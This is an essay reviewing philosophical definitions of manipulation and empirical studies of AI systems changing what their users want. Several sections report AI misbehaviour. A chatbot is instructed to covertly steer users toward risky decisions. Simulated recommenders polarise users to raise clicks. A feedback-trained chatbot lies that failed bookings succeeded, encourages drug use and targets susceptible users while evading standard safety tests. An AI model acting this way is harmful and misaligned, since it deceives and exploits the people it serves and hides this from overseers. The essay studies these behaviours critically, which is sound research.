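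Susser and colleagues apply their account to Uber, the ride-hailing company. Its app showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand, which they consider clearly manipulative. It also told drivers who were about to stop work that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. Such messages exploit people's preoccupation with goals, but Susser and colleagues do not count them as manipulation, because the pressure is not hidden. They would worry if the company secretly timed the messages to arrive when a driver had bills to pay.

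### Open guilt trips and an unnoticed nurse

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is sometimes open. His first example comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and thinks it should. She cancels the trip. Mike hides nothing, and Klenk adds that Janice may know exactly why he is doing it.

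Klenk's digital examples are similar. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to have doubts. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion and loyalty to one's own side. She knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but she still comes away resenting the media and the left. Klenk considers both women manipulated. He also cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it more appalling than reassuring that advertisements can manipulate people without deceiving them. If all manipulation were hidden, Wood would be misunderstanding the word "manipulation", and Klenk doubts that he is.

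Influence can also be hidden and innocent. A patient may not notice what a nurse does for him during an operation, but the nurse is not manipulating him. This example is a weaker objection to the hidden-influence account than the guilt trip is, because Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if the influencer intends to hide it, and the nurse isn't trying to hide anything.

Klenk's other objection doesn't depend on intuitions about Janice. Suppose a car salesman tells a customer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, the salesman manipulates only the customers who don't notice the appeal to their pride, even though he does the same thing to all of them. Klenk thinks this requirement wrongly makes manipulation depend on the target rather than the manipulator, and sometimes on luck.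 The requirement also suggests that victims are at fault for not noticing, and that governments should educate the public rather than restrain manipulators.

Susser and colleagues can answer most of this. They call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that it has to work to count as manipulation, just as deceiving someone has to work but lying to them doesn't. But they also define *manipulative practices* as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's pitch can be a manipulative practice even when it fails, and a regulator can prohibit it without checking who was fooled. But this definition doesn't help with Janice, because her father's strategy never involved hiding anything.

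### Persuaded, coerced or neither

The October version of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* responds to such cases by arguing that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. If that is right, influence that a person knows about is never manipulation.

Klenk recognises the appeal of this reply. If the target of an open influence goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, the influence starts to look like coercion. But coercion leaves someone only one acceptable choice, and Mike doesn't do that to Janice. Her ticket is still valid, and at worst her parents will worry if she goes. If guilt were enough to make going unacceptable to her, any strong enough feeling would be coercion. It isn't clear that she assents to the influence either. She agrees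 to cancel, but she could still object to how her father got her to agree.

Zaire's case fits even less well. She tries to ignore the advertisements, so she does not assent to their influence. The reply implies that the advertisers are coercing her, which is hard to believe because nobody is forcing her to do anything and so far she has only begun to doubt.

Susser and colleagues have a more flexible answer. An open influence is coercion if the target cannot resist it, and if she can resist it but doesn't, bad reasons have moved her. The second description suits Janice quite well, but a weekend of remarks about sick parents is a poor example of rational persuasion. "Moved by bad reasons" may be another name for what Klenk calls open manipulation. The disagreement would then be partly verbal, but it still affects which AI systems a definition covers.

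### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, provide a real version of the guilt trip. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how such apps, including Replika, Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, respond when a user says goodbye. In their first study, they had GPT, OpenAI's language model, play a human user chatting with a companion. They instructed it to open with a question or a casual remark and continue naturally. Two coders then sorted the apps' replies and developed a list of six manipulative tactics, after which two of the researchers checked each reply to a goodbye for manipulation.

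The tactics include making users feel that they are leaving too soon, implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot, and pressing users with questions so that they feel they must answer. A reply can fit any of these descriptions whether or not the user recognises the tactic, so the coding treats open pleading as manipulation, as Klenk would. GPT wrote the users' messages, so this part of the research is evidence of what the apps do, but not of what a person would notice or whether they would stay.

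The verdict is less certain on the hidden-influence account. A user who reads that her companion will be lonely knows that she is being asked to stay, and she can close the app. In that respect, the plea resembles Uber's messages to drivers, which Susser and colleagues do not consider manipulative. But she may not know that the app sends such messages because they keep people talking, or that it sends more of them to users who have mentioned being alone (if it does). Whether the plea counts as covert then depends on whether a hidden reason is enough when the plea itself is open.

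### What has to be hidden?

Cass Sunstein, who helped coin the term "nudge", thinks this problem is a reason not to define manipulation by hiddenness at all. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology behind them in order to avoid being manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that a rough understanding is enough. Smokers can tell that health officials want them to stop, and that the pictures are meant to inform and disgust them. An influence is hidden if it violates assumptions that people can usually rely on. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the same warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated on finding out.

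This standard works less well for new technology, because people have fewer reliable assumptions about it. Most people can guess why a shop puts sweets by the till, but they may have no idea why a video app has put a particular clip first, and the app's engineers may not know either. Carroll and colleagues point out that users can be ignorant of how a system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. They doubt that any general rule could settle which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert.

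Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommend a more detailed definition, which they take from earlier work on subliminal techniques. The traditional example of such a technique is an image that flashes by too quickly for anyone to see it. On the broader definition, a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence people's behaviour and they are likely to remain unaware of any one of the following:

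- the attempt to influence them;
- how the influence works;
- its effects on their decisions, or on how they form their values and beliefs.

The martini lover is unaware of the attempt, because she thinks that her friends are just sharing articles. Uber's drivers know that the company wants them on the road, but they don't understand how the influence works, because they don't know that the map mixes predictions with current demand. Marianne knows about the attempt and has a theory of how it works, but she would be unaware of the effect if she believed that her resentment came entirely from the news. Janice is aware of the attempt, how it works and its effect, so even this broad definition does not cover her father's guilt trip. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but acknowledge that it can fail in cases such as guilt trips.

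The third item may cover too much, because few people know how much any advertisement, friend or cigarette warning has affected them. A smoker who understands why the warning is there may still underestimate how often it puts him off. The definition is therefore only the first stage of a longer check. An assessor would next ask whether the technique significantly reduces people's ability to act according to their own values, and then whether it raises the risk of harm. The warning would presumably pass the second stage, since many smokers want to stop, but this stage makes the test depend on people's values as well as on what they know.

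### Why asking users is a poor test

Carroll and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that we can find out whether an influence is covert by asking people whether they noticed it. Users may be mistaken about what a system does, and even its designers may not understand the strategies it has learned. Asking can also influence the answer. Someone asked "Did the app try to change your mood?" may say yes because people tend to agree with what an interviewer puts to them (acquiescence bias). Or the question may prompt her to think about the app's purpose for the first time, in which case her answer describes what she believes now rather than what she noticed at the time.

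A yes-or-no answer also hides partial awareness. In pilot interviews for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, one participant felt that a chatbot was pushing them somewhere, but could not tell how until labels under the messages named the tactics. Being aware of the attempt but not of how it worked, the participant could truthfully have answered either way.

Experts reading a transcript are not much better at spotting manipulation. When two of the researchers on that project independently labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.352 and 0.486 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them, scoring between 0.010 and 0.106. If people who have studied the tactics cannot reliably agree on where they occur, the tactics may be present even when a user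 does not report them.

Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand a system instead, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do. This avoids leading questions, but it can miss whether people understand how the system affects them. Ana might correctly predict that her app will show her another outrage video tomorrow and still not know that it is changing what she likes.

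Another approach is to tell some people about the influence and see whether it still works on them. If it doesn't, it probably depended on their not knowing.

### Exposing the tactics during the conversation

The *DISARM* researchers ran an experiment of this kind. They recruited 500 Americans online and analysed data from 488. Each participant rated the truth of several statements from 0 to 100, then picked a topic they were unsure about and asked a chatbot for advice on it. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful goal without revealing it. For example, when people asked about managing their money, it nudged them towards high-risk decisions. Each participant sent the chatbot between seven and ten messages.

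The AI looked like an ordinary chatbot to 250 of the participants. The other 238 saw a notice after its third reply, warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic's name, an explanation of how it might be working on them, and the hidden goal it might serve.

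People's beliefs moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's goal without the disclosures and 3.30 points with them, a 78% reduction. After adjusting for topic, the researchers estimated the difference at 12.10 points (95% confidence interval 7.91 to 16.28). People who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 among those who didn't.

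This supports the claim that people can use knowledge of an influence to resist it. Most of the chatbot's effect seems to have depended on users not knowing what it was doing. However, the disclosures also called the tactics manipulative and described possible harm, and no group saw the same warnings on honest advice. Some of the difference may come from a general distrust that would also have led people to reject good advice. The disclosures were also unusually accurate, because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before it wrote each reply and the interface reported that choice. Outside an experiment, a warning system would have to identify tactics from the text alone, which is the task on which the researchers and the language model disagreed.

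The remaining 3.30 points are weak evidence of open manipulation. The chatbot had replied three times before the first notice appeared, so some of the movement may have happened while its tactics were still hidden. The average is also imprecise, and sampling error alone would allow a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.2.

Users' replies to the chatbot are stronger evidence against the idea that awareness restores control. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from the group that saw the disclosures. Users carried on without any resistance in 40.5% of the messages, argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Those who carried on without resistance more often tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and doesn't show which caused which. Some people may have been easier to convince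 from the start. Still, people can know that a chatbot is manipulative and do very little in response.

The experiment also illustrates Klenk's complaint about the car salesman. The chatbot had the same instructions and hidden goal in both groups, so the more natural description is that it tried to manipulate everyone and the disclosures protected some of them. If manipulation had to be successfully hidden, the chatbot would count as having manipulated many of the first 250 people but largely stopped manipulating the other 238 once the labels appeared, even though its behaviour need not have changed. This favours judging a system by its strategy and treating users' awareness as a measure of how well that strategy is likely to work.

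### Does anyone have to intend it?

Susser and colleagues require intent because of how people react when they discover an influence. People know that much of what shapes their experience lies outside their awareness, so discovering another accidental influence doesn't make them feel that their decisions belong to somebody else. But they don't expect deliberate meddling like that in the film *The Truman Show*, where a man's whole life is secretly a television programme.

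This condition is hard for software to meet, because the system must intend the hiding itself. The tests that hold Ana's taste fixed can show that the app aims to change her taste, but not that it aims to keep her from finding out. The app might show her the same videos even if a banner at the top of the screen explained what they were doing to her. A less strict reading of the covert-intent definition requires only that the system aim at the change and that the person happen to be unaware of it.

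Other philosophers set a weaker requirement for intent. Marcia Baron, as Carroll and colleagues summarise her, argues that manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. This describes many companies fairly well. Executives who demand more viewing time and never ask where it comes from meet both conditions, even if none of them has ever thought of changing anyone's taste.

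Klenk's account has moved further from intent over time. In the article on open manipulation, he calls manipulation "careless influence". The manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. For example, Mike wants Janice to stay at home, and would talk about sick parents whether or not this helped her see a good reason to stay. His influence can be open, because his disregard for her reasons is what makes it manipulative. Coercion may be a special case of manipulation that adds force.

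Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames this the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. He also replaces the manipulator's aim with a function. An influence has to be there for a purpose, but nobody has to have that purpose in mind. For example, a subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, even if no particular designer set out to trap anyone. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm has the function of keeping people watching, and it selects an extremist video regardless of whether the viewer has a reason to watch it. Klenk therefore counts the algorithm as manipulative, whatever its designers intended. He cites *Manipulative Machines* (2022), by Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, as taking a related approach.

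A 2021 paper by Kenton and colleagues defines manipulation without referring to intent. As Carroll and colleagues describe the definition, a language model manipulates someone when the person's response benefits the model and the influence has certain features, such as bypassing rational deliberation or producing a faulty state of mind. An auditor applying this definition would examine the person's thinking and the system's reward, and could ignore how the system chose its words.

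### A moving story

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad and might wrongly include a story that plays on people's emotions. For example, a charity's chatbot might tell a user about a girl who walks four hours a day to fetch water, and the user might cry and give £20. The donation counts as a success for the chatbot, and the user hardly deliberated.

Adding an intent condition would not change this result, because the charity intended the story to move people. The covert-intent definition excludes the story because the intent is open, since the user knows that charities want donations and why they tell sad stories. A definition without covertness needs another way to exclude it.

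The indifference view can do so in some cases. Klenk holds that people often have good reasons for emotions and actions that they haven't reflected on. If the charity chose the story because it helps people understand life without a well, the story reveals a reason to give, and the tears it causes don't make it manipulative. If software tried a thousand stories and kept the one that raised the most money, the same story would be manipulative. This distinction is sensible, but nobody could draw it from the story alone. An auditor would have to find out how the charity selected the story, for instance by checking whether the software would also have kept a false one that raised more.

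The indifference view has more trouble with ordinary recommendations. The version of Ana's app that maximises each day's viewing separately never changes her taste, but its function is still to keep her watching. It is as indifferent to her reasons as the version that turned her towards outrage, so both seem to count as manipulative. A chatbot that gives people sound arguments because sound arguments get good ratings would be manipulative too. Klenk accepts a similar conclusion about people. He takes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician uses rational arguments only because they are the most effective way to win votes, and thinks the politician is still manipulating the voters.

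Klenk softens this by treating manipulation as morally neutral. Parents often get small children to do things without revealing the reasons, and he suspects that this is usually permissible. But if the term covers parents, honest politicians and a cooking feed, calling something manipulative is no longer much of a warning. Klenk himself says that it remains a key challenge to avoid classifying generative AI too broadly as manipulative. A regulator who adopted his view would need a further test to distinguish the two versions of Ana's app, most obviously whether the app aims to change her.

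Robert Noggle's account goes to the other extreme. As Susser and colleagues explain it, Noggle argued in 1996 that people's beliefs, desires and emotions have ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things people have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move them away from what the manipulator believes to be the ideal. This excludes the charity, if it believes that its story deserves tears, and the friends who posted articles about alcohol. But it also excludes Mike, who sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty. Barnhill, who invented Mike, wants the ideals to be those that are objectively in the target's interest, so that someone as sincere as Mike can still count as a manipulator.

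Both versions are hard to apply to a companion app that pleads with its users not to leave. On Noggle's version, the app manipulates users only if it has a view of what they ought to feel and tries to make them feel something else. An app that has learned only which replies keep people talking may have no such view, in which case it could never manipulate anyone. On Barnhill's version, the app's view doesn't matter, but somebody has to decide whether staying for another hour is in the user's interest.

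## How do AI systems change what their users want?

AI systems can change what people want by changing what they see and do. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that preferences and behaviour influence each other. For example, a man who plays jazz because he likes it may have started because a friend left some records at his flat, and only later come to like it.

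Franklin and colleagues add two other influences on preferences. One is the setting in which people choose, including what is in front of them and what others around them do. The other is ability, since people tend to prefer activities they find easy. A recommender system can affect all three influences. It selects what appears on the screen, can make one video easier to reach than another, and gets people to watch things they may then grow to like.

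If people's behaviour also forms their preferences, a nudge may still affect them after it ends. For example, a shop that puts crisps by the till sells more crisps today, and some of its customers may go looking for crisps next month. This matters for the common defence that nudging influences only what people do and leaves all their options open.

Repeated exposure can have a similar effect. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that the more often people see a type of content, the more they tend to accept and like it. Recommenders also tend to show popular items more often, which brings them more clicks and makes them even more popular. Ashton and Franklin argue that the two effects together push users towards the same narrow set of tastes and make them easier to predict. This benefits the system's owner, even if nobody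 planned it.

### Defending a view one never gave

People can also be wrong about their own preferences, and may believe a false record of them. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first experiment on choice blindness, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the picture. In three of the 15 trials, a card trick left them holding the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

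Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried something similar with moral opinions. They approached people in a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each participant rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principles, while the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

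Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

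The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants noticed 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Those who noticed a reversal generally thought that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

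More than half of participants (53%) also argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once, as judged unanimously by three raters who did not know the original answers. A lack of real opinions does not fully explain this. The undetected reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer had been a 1 or a 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

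However, people can argue for a view for a minute without adopting it. Hall and colleagues explained the trick at the end, so they could not see whether the new opinions would have lasted. Ashton and Franklin cite the experiment and say that participants often altered their views to match the false record, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) mentions studies in which people came to like the swapped-in option more, but this was within seconds of the choice.

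An app that tells a listener "You love sad piano music" is also giving her a record of her own taste. If the record is wrong, she may accept it and even think of reasons it is right. The clipboard experiment makes this plausible but is indirect evidence. The participants had filled in the page themselves a few minutes earlier, so they had better reason to trust it than most people have to trust an app.

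### Did the system find the taste or create it?

Suppose the woman who went online to fix her bicycle tyre opened one in ten of the bunker videos the service recommended to her in March, and four in ten by September. The service's engineers might conclude that their recommender has improved. Ashton and Franklin warn that a result like this is hard to interpret. The recommender may have become better informed about its users, their tastes may have shifted, or it may have trained them to act in ways that raise its score.

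The same numbers could have four explanations. The service may have improved its selection without changing the user's taste, by showing her the construction videos she already liked and dropping the ones about the end of the world. Or she may have come to like bunkers by watching videos about them. Her taste may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the service, such as a flood in her town. Or she may like bunkers no more than before, but have discovered that opening a video is the quickest way to stop the service from offering it again.

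The engineers could rule out the first explanation by showing her the same kind of selection in September as in March. For example, they could pick 20 bunker videos at random and see how many she opens. If she still opens about one in ten, the recommender has become better at choosing for her. If she opens more, something about her has changed, but the engineers don't yet know why.

Measuring how much recommendations change what users want requires a comparison with people who didn't get them. Suppose a platform randomly divides 2,000 new users into two equal groups and recommends bunker videos to only one group for six months. At the start, both groups open 10% of the bunker videos in a random selection. At the end, the group that got recommendations opens 25% and the other group opens 15%. The natural shift, the change that would have happened anyway, is therefore 5 percentage points, and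 the recommendations added another 10.

An experiment like this measures an average effect, so it can't show whether this particular woman would have become interested in bunkers without the service. It may also understate the effect if people in the comparison group hear about bunkers from friends in the other group. It tests only one kind of video, so to measure the effect of the whole recommender, the engineers would have to turn it off for some users, for instance by showing them posts in chronological order.

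Ordinary usage logs usually lack such a comparison, because the system chose what each person saw based on their past behaviour. Logs are more useful if the system sometimes picks items at random and records when it does so, since those picks amount to a small experiment. But even a good experiment measures behaviour, which may not show what people want. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour without making assumptions about what is good for her. A man who watches videos until 3 a.m. may want to watch them, or he may want to sleep but be bad at stopping.

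Ashton and Franklin connect the problem to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which it should learn from human behaviour. If the machine's actions also change people's behaviour and preferences, it could meet this objective by making people want whatever is easiest for it to provide.

### Changing the users instead of predicting them

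*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration, in simulations, that a system can learn to change its users without anyone telling it to. One example is a recommender whose developers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such a change in users auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it will later receive.

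An AI system can change what its users want by changing who uses it or what each user likes. For example, a news site that runs inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away and make the remaining readers more interested in such stories. Not all such changes are bad. A system that warns drivers about collisions is meant to make its own predictions false by getting the drivers to brake.

One apparent safeguard is to train systems to maximise only immediate reward. Ana's video app had no incentive to change her taste when it maximised each day's viewing separately. Krueger and colleagues tested this safeguard with a simple game in which an algorithm plays against its own previous move. Each round, it can cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. An algorithm that maximises only its current score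 should therefore always defect, even though always cooperating would earn more over time.

Ordinary training gave this result, but the behaviour often changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of an algorithm side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The algorithms frequently cooperated when the population was large. None of them was designed to look ahead, but those that had cooperated in the last round were now earning more, so training tended to keep them. Moving the algorithms between copies of the game largely solved the problem, because an algorithm that cooperated no longer received the benefit itself.

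Q-learning, a standard method in which a system estimates how much reward each action brings, sometimes failed the test even without population-based training. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that was supposed to maximize only the current round's reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its cooperation came right after a round in which it had also cooperated, and it therefore overestimated the reward from cooperating.

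The researchers then simulated a news site. At each step, a user of some type arrived, a small neural network chose which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicked on an article. Two rules determined how users changed:

- seeing a topic at the top always made that type of user more interested in it;
- users came back more often if the top article interested them, and less often if it did not.

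Population-based training made the recommender more accurate than ordinary training did, and changed the users more. Their interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. Users changed more only when the recommender predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. At lower accuracy, they changed less than under ordinary training. Moving the recommenders between copies of the site, which had worked in the game, did not work well here.

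The simulated users would have changed under any recommender, because the researchers wrote the rules that way. But the simulation shows that a different training method can increase the change, even if the developers keep the same score and the same users. A company might therefore test a recommender, find that it does not exploit its influence on users, and later switch to a more powerful training method that makes it do so.

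### Polarising a user on purpose

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that does look ahead. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions or preferences to increase later engagement. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if the same training, in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences, would lead it to make at least one different recommendation. This is the same test as retraining Ana's app on users with fixed tastes.

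The recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. The others were a matching "strong right" user, two moderates and a centrist. The recommender had data only on what it had shown and what the user had clicked.

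Kasirzadeh and Evans also let the system change its users. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the other side, their likelihood of clicking on posts from their own side rose, to a maximum of 75%. This rule was based on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

Through Q-learning, the recommender found and exploited the rule. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session it mostly showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Opposing posts did not change the centrist's preferences, and the recommender showed him what he already liked. It used the same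 three stages on partisan users who had not appeared in its training.

This can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one reduces clicks by an average of 0.3. If eight such posts were enough to bring the user to the 75% maximum, the system would lose 2.4 clicks on them, then gain about 5 from the next 15 left-wing posts.

In the simulation, however, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a simpler recommender earned almost as much reward as one that tampered, without deliberately polarising anyone. It chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Even so, the system that tampered learned to do so every time they retrained it. A company could therefore end up with a polarising recommender for very little gain.

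The result depends heavily on the assumptions about users. The simulated people never close the app because they are annoyed by posts they dislike, their opinions don't drift back, and nothing outside the feed affects them. Real users might leave while the recommender is showing them posts they rarely click on. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model greatly simplified, and say it shows that a recommender can exploit user tampering but reveals less about how this would happen on a real platform.

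*Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Mondragón Briseño (2024), used a simulation to compare open and covert influence on readers who use a book recommender. The simulated readers' preferences changed by 9.79% when the recommender covertly prioritised certain books, by 4.01% when readers were aware of its intentions, and by 2.58% when it prioritised nothing. These figures follow from the model's rules about how readers respond, so they can illustrate but not confirm the idea that awareness protects people.

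### Training chatbots on users' approval

Chatbots have more ways to influence people than feeds do, because they can write something new for each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like the well-rated ones. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

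Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected problems:

- users asked for support with a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged them;
- users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it;
- users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking;
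- users asked about politics in ways that revealed their own opinions.

Before the training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except for some about first-time harmful actions. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and strongly agreeing with extreme political views. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

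The users who were tempted by drugs already wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to supply it. The undecided users are a better example of an AI system changing what people want. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking and similar actions, which made these users much more likely to go ahead. The simulation assumed that they would then have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore gained by changing their minds, much as the political recommender gained by polarising its users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

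In the booking conversations, users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted that the booking had failed. Besides lying about the failure, the chatbot sometimes tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who decided not to go would no longer mind that the booking had failed.

Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers divided the users in the support conversations into two groups. One group approved of harmful encouragement and had background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other preferred good advice and had descriptions that suggested they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour,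 while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The exact wording of the descriptions didn't matter, and the chatbot still singled out susceptible users when nothing described them as gullible.

No one instructed the chatbot to look for vulnerable people. It got the most approval by treating the two groups differently, and the descriptions gave it enough information to tell them apart. This also makes the harmful behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because nothing in those tests would trigger the harmful replies. A company that reads a few hundred ordinary conversations could easily miss them too.

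Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing harmful behaviour. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie but led it to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to flag as harmful.

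In its written reasoning during the support conversations, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

Unlike the political recommender, this chatbot did not plan far ahead. The researchers trained it on conversations of only one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-term training improve.

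The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since it is enough for a few people to reward harmful replies. That is a reasonable argument about the ratings, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could change real people's minds as easily as it changed the simulated ones. The researchers also cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to persuade real evaluators that wrong answers were correct. This is evidence that models can learn to mislead people, but it concerns people's beliefs about an answer rather than what they want.

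### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments test whether systems in actual use change the people who use them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one run on the social media platform X in the summer of 2023. X let its users choose between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a chronological feed that showed posts only from accounts they followed. The researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

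Before the experiment, about three quarters of the participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who kept the same feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
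|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On a combined measure of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect is small, and its size is uncertain because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. Those participants had also chosen not to use the default setting, so they may respond to the algorithm differently from other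 users.

The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

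Switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by looking at which accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations, and some users started following conservative activists as a result. They kept following these accounts after switching to the chronological feed, so they continued to see the activists' posts. This is an example of behaviour and preferences reinforcing each other. It also means that a former algorithm user's chronological feed is not a good guide to what they would have seen if they had never used the algorithm.

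This may help explain why earlier research found so little. Gauthier and colleagues describe a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which academics ran in cooperation with Meta, which owns both platforms. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. If algorithms have most of their effect when people first encounter them, a study that switches them off years later would miss it. But one would expect the same result if the algorithms had never had much effect on attitudes. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to introduce the algorithm to people who had not used it before, as happened for some participants on X.

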